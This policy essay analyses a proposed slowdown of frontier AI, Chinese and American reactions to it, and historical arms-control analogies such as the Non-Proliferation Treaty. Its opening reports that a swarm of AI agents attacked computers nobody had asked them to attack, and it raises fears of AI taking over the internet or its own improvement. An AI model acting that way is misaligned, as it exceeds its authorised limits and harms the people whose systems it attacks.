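In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within six to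 twelve months. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer.

In the first of Amodei's three steps, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, which would need government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a critical opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of possible agreement with China within this third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei wrote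 that pacing does not mean halting, so a freeze would be at the far end of his plan.

Amodei did not want a slowdown to cost the United States its lead. In a passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore wanted Washington to keep denying China the most powerful chips and the machines to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on the use of data centres outside China. Yet he accepted that slowing AI everywhere would require China's cooperation. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, thought Beijing would ask what such cooperation could look like while Washington was restricting China's computing power.

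Amodei's measures could widen the American lead a good deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese companies follow by distilling American models, reusing methods that American companies have already proven, and sometimes stealing secrets. On the index used earlier, where the frontier gains about 14 points a year, the longer delay would mean an American lead of about 16 points instead of 8. The measures would probably stop only part of this copying, since some ideas spread through blog posts and conversation. But a freeze signed after they had worked would lock in a larger gap than one signed today.

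### How Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars read it

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial the next day. It wrote that Amodei wanted to choke off China first, widen the technology gap, and only then negotiate a conditional slowdown. This is the fear of lock-in, with the added complaint that the gap would grow before a slowdown locked it in.

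The order of events is the editors' interpretation. Amodei wrote that his steps need not come strictly in order, and in November he described coordination with China and export controls as happening at the same time. The editors were right that he combined a request for China's cooperation with measures meant to hold it back. They were less consistent about whether those measures would work, because they also called containing China a delusion, and controls that couldn't work wouldn't widen the gap.

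Officials were milder. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that everyone should work together. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) includes a fuller version of his statement, in which he neither endorses nor rejects slowing down.

Reports differ on what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan writes that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Korea Times links the ministry's complaint about an American "monopoly" to a US government advisory, issued a few days before the essay, that accused Chinese companies of malicious distillation. The ministry may therefore have been responding more to Washington's accusation than to Amodei's proposal.

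In an essay published on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models could find software vulnerabilities at scale and endanger China's critical infrastructure, and that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's "political, institutional, and ideological security". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also called for China to build its system for managing AI risks faster.

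The danger Chen describes comes mainly from other people using AI against China, so a freeze would only partly reduce it. The Americans would have to stop building better hacking models but could keep the ones they have, while China would give up the chance to match them. A government that fears AI mostly for this reason will care a lot about who is ahead, or in Grieco's terms, have a high k.

Stan also describes the views of three Chinese researchers interviewed by Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal hostile and saw the same contradiction as Lee. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".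 That may help explain why Chinese officials and editors took one executive's essay so seriously.

Other commentators raised the commitment problem from Beijing's side, doubting that the Americans would keep to a slowdown at all. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) offered some evidence for this doubt, noting that the same companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

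These writers mostly assume that China is catching up. Ma said that American companies were nervous because Chinese models had improved so fast, and Qi's article cites the 2.7% gap reported by Stanford as evidence. The lock-in complaint depends on this assumption. The critics have written little about the case in which American research pulls further ahead and a freeze would protect China.

### What the replies leave open

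The criticism came less than two weeks before Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump on 24 September. A government that would reject any freeze would publish such articles, but so would one that hoped to get chips in exchange for accepting one. If, hypothetically, the first government had a 95% chance of publishing them and the second had an 80% chance, a reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of outright refusal only from 50% to about 54%. The articles are weak evidence of refusal unless the second government would have been much less likely to publish them.

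Amodei also did not offer China a role in enforcement. China Daily, another state newspaper, compared his plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The MIRI draft would address much of that objection, because China would help write the rules and hold a veto. It would not address the objection that the gap would stay where it is. It would also add the burden of policing others, which none of the Chinese critics discussed because nobody had asked China to do it.

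The replies are even harder to interpret because the slowdown and the chip controls came in the same essay, so an angry response could be about either. A proposal to slow down that also eased the controls would be a better test. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two governments to discuss pacing directly in their September dialogue. The results the governments announced covered risks, benefits and incidents, but not pace.

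Even the harshest Chinese critics did not deny the danger. Global Times acknowledged in its own investigation that legitimate safety concerns need global discussion. The China Daily article quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* accused Amodei of trying "to blunt China's AI advance" but supported the planned safety dialogue with Washington. China's standards agency and its internet regulator have also warned that AI may develop beyond human control and needs monitoring.

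Support for actual limits is harder to find. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, which opposes slowing down, reports that two Chinese academics joined the American senator Bernie Sanders on stage in spring 2026 to warn about the "existential threat" of AI. It describes the academics as affiliated with the Communist Party. Their appearance suggests that Chinese scholars can express this fear abroad, but it does not show that they want a freeze or that China would help enforce one.

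### The American fear of falling behind

President Trump rejected the slowdown too, calling such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. "We're leading China in AI", he said, and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had put the US lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

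American and Chinese critics make opposite complaints. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the plan would help China, while Global Times thought it would contain China. They have different slowdowns in mind: the Chinese critics mainly object to one that both countries keep, because it would preserve the American lead, while Johnson and Trump fear one that only the United States keeps. Amodei shares some of their worry, and told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Good inspection could reassure the Americans, but it would not answer the Chinese complaint, because a well-enforced freeze preserves the American lead more reliably than a poorly enforced one.

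Some of the American alarm is also self-interested. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for policies from export controls to lighter regulation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but complained that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Nobody had explained, for instance, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, Bauschard argued.

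If leaders believe their own slogans, though, those beliefs affect what kind of deal is possible. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth only 2, and an 11% chance that the other side will hold back is enough for a country to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, each country would need a 50% chance. At 10 or above, no amount of trust would be enough. "Whoever wins AI wins" suggests a value near 10, unless the speaker also thinks the winner might lose control of what it has built.

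The New Indian Express piece describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that supports a similar point. Its outcomes depend on the size of the gap, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure the players are that there is a prize to win. In one outcome, both sides would like to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the article, Amodei assumes that China would sprint and wants to stop it with chip controls. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe.

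A large enough chip shortage would presumably also stop the sprint, because China could not win it. But a shortage would give Beijing no reason to help restrain others. Beijing would help only if it feared the same catastrophe, and Chen's essay suggests that China's security minister is mainly worried about American hackers.

The ChinaTalk estimate also weakens the American fear. If following American models closely gives China about six months of progress, and American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have six months less American progress to learn from. China would then slow down without agreeing to anything. The article uses this to argue that the United States should regulate on its own. It would also make Washington less willing to compensate China for signing an agreement, at least for a modest slowdown. A freeze lasting decades would still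 need China's cooperation, since Chinese companies could eventually make progress without American models to follow.

### November: a second essay and a narrower agreement

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which is mostly about American law. It proposes legislation based on five principles, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He praised the new incident channel with China and described his third step as coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls". Chinese critics had already attacked this combination, and the essay offered them nothing new.

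Chinese officials don't seem to have answered it publicly, at least in the English-language press. That month they were responding to Washington's actions. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a pact to protect AI supply chains. Asked about it the next day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). When Washington tightened its chip rules, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rules went against what the two leaders had agreed (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

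Xi's own words at the Shenzhen meeting were friendlier. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes his call to keep AI "under human control". But that is much easier to endorse than slowing down, because a country can promise human control and still build the most powerful model it can.

Bessent said the two leaders agreed at that meeting that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and The Straits Times quoted him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement takes no chips or models away from either side, so neither falls behind by accepting it. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not gone into definitions of any wider safeguards, according to Realitatea's Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

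## How states without nuclear weapons read the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and which part China would play

The United States has once before agreed with a weaker rival to stop other countries from building something that both of them already had. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and all other members promise never to have any. If China signed an AI freeze while in second place, it might resemble West Germany, which renounced nuclear weapons and accepted foreign inspections, or the Soviet Union, which had far fewer warheads than the United States but wrote the treaty with it and kept its own arsenal.

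### The bargain, article by article

The official text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles, and seven of them contain the bargain.

Articles I, II and IX divide the members into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these five to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or to help countries without the bomb make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them. The cut-off date favoured China, which had first tested a bomb in 1964, although it did not join the treaty until 1992. India first tested in 1974, so it could only have joined as a country without the bomb.

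Article III requires members without the bomb to put all their peaceful nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check records and measure stocks to make sure nobody diverts material to a weapon. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty.

In return, Article IV gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help others obtain it should do so. Under Article VI, all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no date, number of warheads or penalty. Article X gave the treaty a first term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

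The Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to immediately give up the option of building them and accept inspections, while the nuclear powers would disarm later, if they still wanted to. This created a commitment problem. The weaker states' main leverage was the treaty's initial 25-year term, because they could threaten not to renew it.

### The complaints of countries that could have built a bomb

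An American history of the negotiations, declassified by the U.S. Department of State, has entries under "Problem Countries" for Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. Only Romania belonged to the Soviet alliance, and at least four of the others were American allies.

Much of the opposition from countries without the bomb was commercial. According to an account from the IAEA, they expected the nuclear powers to profit from the civilian spin-offs of weapons work. They also feared that safeguards would enable industrial espionage, and insisted that inspectors visit the nuclear powers' civilian plants too. West Germany, Italy and Japan were especially sensitive about further restrictions because they had already had to forgo the bomb.

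The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research reported that West Germans worried inspectors from Communist countries might steal industrial secrets, and that Moscow might hamper West German research by making accusations about civilian projects. British diplomats heard similar fears of spying in Brussels, The Hague and Rome, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. The Belgian, Dutch and Italian governments also feared that the IAEA would take over the work of Euratom, the European Community's own atomic agency.

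These fears were slow to fade. In an Australian document, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a German official contradicted a colleague who had called the worry about spying a dead issue. The official also complained that the treaty treated raw uranium like the refined material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Germany wanted inspectors to check only production totals for raw uranium, but had not pressed the point because little of its business depended on it.

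According to declassified papers reported by The Japan Times (2012), Japan argued in 1969 that the nuclear powers should face the same inspections as everyone else. The United States resisted strongly, so Japan asked instead for Euratom's terms, under which the Europeans' own inspections would count as IAEA inspections. A Japanese memorandum described by the Wilson Center also favoured a treaty of limited duration, so that Japan could change its policy later.

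The negotiators addressed some of these complaints. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to let the IAEA inspect their civilian plants. Euratom kept its inspectors, and in 1973 its members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement that let the IAEA check Euratom's inspections without replacing them. The fear of industrial decline seems to have been exaggerated, since West Germany and Japan later built large nuclear power industries with their own uranium enrichment plants.

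Beijing would have more reason than West Germany did to worry about inspectors, because the MIRI draft would put American officials inside Chinese data centres. China also has no equivalent of Euratom to send friendlier inspectors. But unlike West Germany, it would gain the right to send its own people into the stronger power's most important sites. The draft also relies partly on monitoring equipment, which reveals less than a visiting engineer might learn.

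India's objection was more fundamental. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the nuclear tests that India had carried out that May. He complained that the old nonproliferation regime approved the bombs of the UN Security Council's five permanent members while preaching disarmament to everyone else. India had wanted either global disarmament or equal security for all, and it lay between two nuclear powers, Pakistan and a rising China. Singh asked why deterrence wouldn't work in India if it worked in the West.

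India feared that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would lock it in behind China. By 1968, China had been testing nuclear weapons for four years, and the treaty would have made its lead permanent. Under an AI freeze, China would be the country behind, as India was then.

### Why most countries signed anyway

According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), 57 states had joined the treaty by the end of 1970, and it had 191 signatories by 2021. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

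Protection by a superpower is part of the explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, notes that Washington and Moscow each protected many countries that had no nuclear weapons. Those countries could do without them if they were sure their protector would defend them against the other superpower.

The National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless"* describes conservatives' fear that the treaty would leave West Germany exposed to Moscow. Yet so many American nuclear weapons were in the country that the US ambassador called it "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world". Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty. West Germany signed it in November 1969, the month after Willy Brandt succeeded him.

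The threat of losing protection also restrained allies. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969, concludes that a patron may have to threaten to abandon its ally as well as protect it. Many West Germans thought they had no real choice but to join the treaty, because both superpowers, Britain and practically all of Europe wanted them to, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Bell (2023) lists South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan as other friendly countries that Washington coerced or persuaded out of their nuclear programmes.

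A country could also give up the bomb more easily if it expected its neighbours to do the same. The historian Hal Brands takes this point from Coe and Vaynman in *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017). A state that renounces the bomb falls behind only if others build it, so each government the superpowers forced to comply made it less risky for its neighbours to comply willingly.

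Civilian technology mattered too, particularly after India's test in 1974. Italy, Japan and South Korea had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and all three ratified within about two years. O'Mahoney finds that the test spurred the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada to act. South Korea, for example, was buying a Canadian reactor at the time, so it could not easily refuse to ratify.

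Two of these four reasons, civilian technology and the expectation that others will comply, could also apply to China in an AI freeze. The other two could not apply in the same way, because China has no protector that could threaten to abandon it and is much harder to pressure than South Korea was in 1975.

### Disarmament and the 25-year term

When the treaty's 25-year term ran out, its members met in New York and extended it indefinitely in May 1995. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons got some promises, mainly a set of principles that called for a treaty banning nuclear tests, which negotiators completed in 1996 (Nautilus Institute's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control*). The conference also passed a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which has still not been created.

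When the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the treaty permanently, they gave up their best threat in exchange for promises they couldn't enforce. Whether the nuclear powers have honoured Article VI depends on how compliance is measured. The world had close to 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature and 12,241 in January 2025. But most of the reduction came from American and Russian decisions at the end of the Cold War, and those two countries still hold 90% of the total.

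New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Three months later, the latest Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference failed after four weeks of talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence the American delegation insisted on, which said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under safeguards.

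The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames regional disputes for all three failures and thinks review conferences should not focus on them. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) instead blames disagreement over disarmament. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) suggests that both explanations are partly right, because negotiators had already cut the call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

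Chinese officials considering an AI freeze could draw two lessons from this record. A promise of later equality is worth little without a date and a way to enforce it, and a treaty that needs renewing gives the weaker side more power than a permanent one. The attacks on Iran are a separate warning, because safeguards did not protect the sites Iran had placed under them, though many governments thought Iran had broken its obligations. China is much harder to attack, but under a freeze it would still have to give Washington a list of its large data centres.

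### How the weaker superpower came to share the work

The Soviet Union's experience of the treaty was very different from that of states without nuclear weapons. In 1967 it was far behind the United States, with about 8,000 warheads to the United States' 31,000 or so by later estimates. Yet on 24 August that year the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts of the treaty.

The hardest question was whether American allies, above all West Germany, would get any control over nuclear weapons. The United States had begun placing nuclear bombs in Western Europe in 1954, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), and later considered a nuclear force owned jointly with its allies. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) traces the compromise to talks between 1964 and 1966. The United States dropped its plan for a joint force, and the Soviet Union stopped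 objecting to American bombs in Europe as long as Americans controlled them. The Soviet Union, the weaker superpower, thus got the ban on allied control that it badly wanted written into the treaty.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman try to explain why the rival superpowers cooperated. Other scholars had seen the treaty either as a grand bargain that most states accepted freely or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman combine these views in a game-theoretic model. They use the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes hid it, and cooperated at the expense of other states.

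As an invented example, suppose stopping the spread of the bomb is worth 20 units of effort to each superpower, and forcing one unwilling country to comply takes 4. If the superpowers split the effort, each contributes 2 units per country, so coercing nine countries is worthwhile but coercing eleven is not. If 30 countries could build a bomb, at least 20 or so must therefore comply willingly. A superpower acting alone would contribute all 4 units per country and could coerce only four countries before the effort stopped being worthwhile. It would also risk losing those countries to its rival, which could offer them the help the first superpower had refused.

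Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each saw advantages in letting selected friends have the bomb until those friends became difficult. France quarrelled with the United States within NATO. The Soviet Union helped China's bomb programme until 1959 and soon had a hostile nuclear neighbour. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and found support for it. In a well-known case from 1977 that fits the theory, Soviet satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop.

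The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who stressed Moscow's fear of West Germany, doubts that troublesome allies were the cause. He thinks the two superpowers had to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He also shows that enforcement was selective. A Soviet diplomat said the treaty "is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had accepted the treaty, and Moscow kept quiet, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington was similarly lenient towards Israel and Pakistan when it needed them.

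If Coe and Vaynman are right, China will want to police its partners on AI after one of them has used a powerful model in ways that hurt China, which doesn't seem to have happened yet. If Nuti is right, China will police the countries it fears and overlook its friends. Either way, China has little reason now to police its partners.

### China's path from denunciation to membership

China had no part in writing the treaty and rejected it from the start. In 1968 the official People's Daily called it a fraud devised by the two superpowers. Beijing argued at the time that the danger of nuclear weapons depended on who held them, and that a treaty written by the two largest holders mainly protected their monopoly. Global Times made a similar complaint about Amodei in September 2026.

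China's position softened once it had a stake in the system. It took its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and joined the IAEA in 1984. In 1991 France announced that it would sign the NPT, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. China was also trying to repair its foreign relations after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In August 1991 it announced that it would join the treaty, and it did so in March 1992.

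By the time China joined the treaty it had once called a fraud, the terms suited it well. It joined as a nuclear-weapon state, so it didn't have to give up any warheads or admit inspectors to its military sites. The treaty sets no limit on the number of warheads, and China's arsenal grew from a couple of hundred to about 600 by 2025. Its change of mind about the treaty is therefore weak evidence that it would accept an AI freeze, which would stop its own programme.

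China's record as an enforcer is more informative. Western governments had long accused it of helping Pakistan's bomb programme, and in 1996 it promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Between 2006 and 2017 it repeatedly voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, its only formal ally. In 2022, when its relations with Washington were much worse, China and Russia vetoed more sanctions. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, wrote in January 2026 that the two countries now undermine sanctions they once supported.

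This suggests that Beijing is willing to press a partner, at least when the partner's weapons could start a war on China's border. It also suggests that China's help weakens when its relations with Washington worsen, and a freeze would need that help for decades.

### Which seat China would hold

The MIRI draft would give China some of the Soviet Union's privileges and most of West Germany's obligations.

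| | Soviet Union under the NPT | West Germany under the NPT | China under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | Yes, with the United States | No, though its objections changed some | Yes, with the United States |
| Must stop its own programme | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must admit foreign inspectors | No | Yes | Yes, including Americans |
| Helps to police others | Yes | Very little | Yes |
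| May still catch up with the United States | Yes | No | Not in models |

The Soviet Union used the freedom in the last row to build up its stockpile, which overtook the American one in the late 1970s. It never had to decide whether keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany was worth staying behind the United States, with about one warhead for every four American ones. China would face that kind of choice, so the Soviet example shows only that a trailing power will help hold others back while it catches up, not that it will help enforce a freeze on itself.

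Under the MIRI draft, a column for the United States would look almost the same as China's, except that the United States is ahead. Singh's charge of apartheid was about different rules for different countries, so it doesn't fit a deal in which both powers obey the same ceiling. China would complain instead that equal rules preserve an unequal starting position. Singh's charge would fit the slowdown sized to keep the American lead, because the two countries would have different limits.

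It would also fit the relation between the two powers and everyone else, since either power could refuse an Indian company's medium-sized training run, but India could not refuse any of theirs. Jaswant Singh's successors could make the argument in his essay again with few changes, and this time China would be one of the two countries writing the rules.

China might value that seat for its own sake. Cameron argues in *What History Can Teach* that Cold War arms control served partly to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance, because both governments feared that such challenges could upset the balance between them and lead to war. If Beijing wanted recognition as Washington's equal, a council of two would give it that. But China has spent years presenting itself as the champion of countries that such a council would exclude.

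### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is secure retaliation, the ability to hit back devastatingly after an enemy strikes first. By the late 1960s, enough Soviet missiles would have survived an American attack to destroy much of the United States. In Powell's terms, the American lead of about 23,000 warheads had therefore lost most of its military value, so Moscow could accept it.

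So far, owning the second-best AI model does not guarantee that China could inflict terrible damage on the owner of the best one. China would have to rely on its nuclear weapons for deterrence, which should be enough unless AI helped the United States find China's submarines and mobile missiles or disable the systems that command them. A freeze would make that less likely, but Beijing would still have to trust that today's models cannot already do it.

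Beyond a certain number, more nuclear weapons add little. A few hundred that can survive an attack may deter an enemy that has thousands, as China assumed for decades. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar threshold. If it doesn't, China could never regard its own AI capability as enough.

Under the NPT, West Germany agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, which it had never owned and couldn't have sold. A better AI model, by contrast, is a commercial product, and training it uses the same chips as permitted work. The industrial disadvantage that worried West Germany was a side effect of the treaty. For Alibaba or DeepSeek, it would be the main effect of a freeze, although the same limits would apply to their American competitors.

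Enforcement could also be looser for nuclear weapons than for an AI freeze. Since 1970, India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them too. Many scholars still count the treaty as a success because they had expected dozens of nuclear states. A proponent of the MIRI draft could not accept even one superintelligence. The United States and China could not overlook a partner's AI project the way Moscow overlooked India's nuclear program and Washington overlooked Israel's, so China would have to press partners that the Soviet Union would have left alone.

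## Other arms limits offered to a power that was behind

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit China's own arsenal. Five other offers more closely resemble an AI freeze because each would have limited the weaker side itself, and the weaker side refused three of them. Japan received an offer to limit its navy in the winter of 1921–22, and the Soviet Union received an offer in 1946, before it had an atomic bomb. The other three went to China. Two concerned nuclear tests, in 1963 and 1996, and one concerned the size of its arsenal, up to late 2026.

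### The Baruch Plan: equality at the end

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, told the other members that his country was ready to give them up. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry and license the rest. A dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would then be an obvious warning sign. The MIRI draft treats undeclared clusters of AI chips in much the same way.

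The order of the steps in Baruch's plan favoured the United States, which was ahead. An "adequate system for control" had to be working, with punishments agreed, before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how. Baruch wanted the stages written into the authority's charter but proposed no dates. A survey of the world's uranium would come early, so foreign surveyors could have been at work in the Soviet Union while American factories were still making bombs. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to use its UN veto to protect a violator.

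Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have lost some of that time, while American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb. The plan did offer the trailing side something, because the authority would have spread its plants around the world. Baruch warned that a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months. A plant on Soviet soil would have brought the Soviet Union nearer to a bomb than when it signed, but only once the authority had built it.

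Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) put an outright ban first. Governments would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a contemporary newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The United States would have lost its bombs before anyone had built a system of inspection, while the Soviet Union would have given up nothing it already had. Gromyko also argued that the secret could not stay with one country for ever.

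The Soviet Union abstained when the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, on the grounds that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, the Soviet Union also would not give up its veto and kept up a crash programme to build its own bomb.

Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In November 1946 Molotov suggested creating an institute for international control through the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The American monopoly, which the plan would have prolonged, ended less than three years later, when the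 Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: a smaller fleet and quieter neighbours

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, Japan accepted an explicitly lower limit than its rivals. The treaty capped capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3, according to EBSCO. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the Americans could have fifteen ships of the maximum size and the Japanese nine. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%.

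The chief Japanese delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, was an admiral and the navy minister, and he overruled the officers who protested. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and healthy finances. The Japanese delegation had said at the start that it wanted to escape a defence burden "that stifles our industry", as quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Without a treaty, Japan would have had to race against a much richer country.

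Kato also obtained compensation. Article XIX stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from building up most of their bases in the western Pacific, including the American ones in Guam and the Philippines. The United States also had two oceans to guard. If it had split its capital ships evenly between them, it would have had 262,500 tons in the Pacific against Japan's 315,000, and no strong base near Japan to operate them from. The balance in Japan's own waters was therefore better for Japan than the overall ratio.

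The settlement lasted about fourteen years. A 1930 treaty extended the limits to smaller warships, which angered Japanese officers who had never accepted the lower ratio. They gained influence as the armed forces came to dominate politics. The Americans had not built all the ships they were entitled to, so Japan's prospects in a race looked better than in 1922. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and it left at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit.

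Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty when the trend was against it and left when the trend, or its estimate of it, had improved. If Chinese chip factories caught up during a long AI freeze, Beijing could have the same reason to leave. Any compensation given to China would also be hard to take back. Once Japan had left the treaty, the United States could legally fortify Guam again, but Japanese troops took the island within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

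### Two test bans and two Chinese answers

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Together they had already carried out hundreds of tests, and they could continue testing underground. China had not yet tested a weapon, and its first test, less than fifteen months later, was in the atmosphere.

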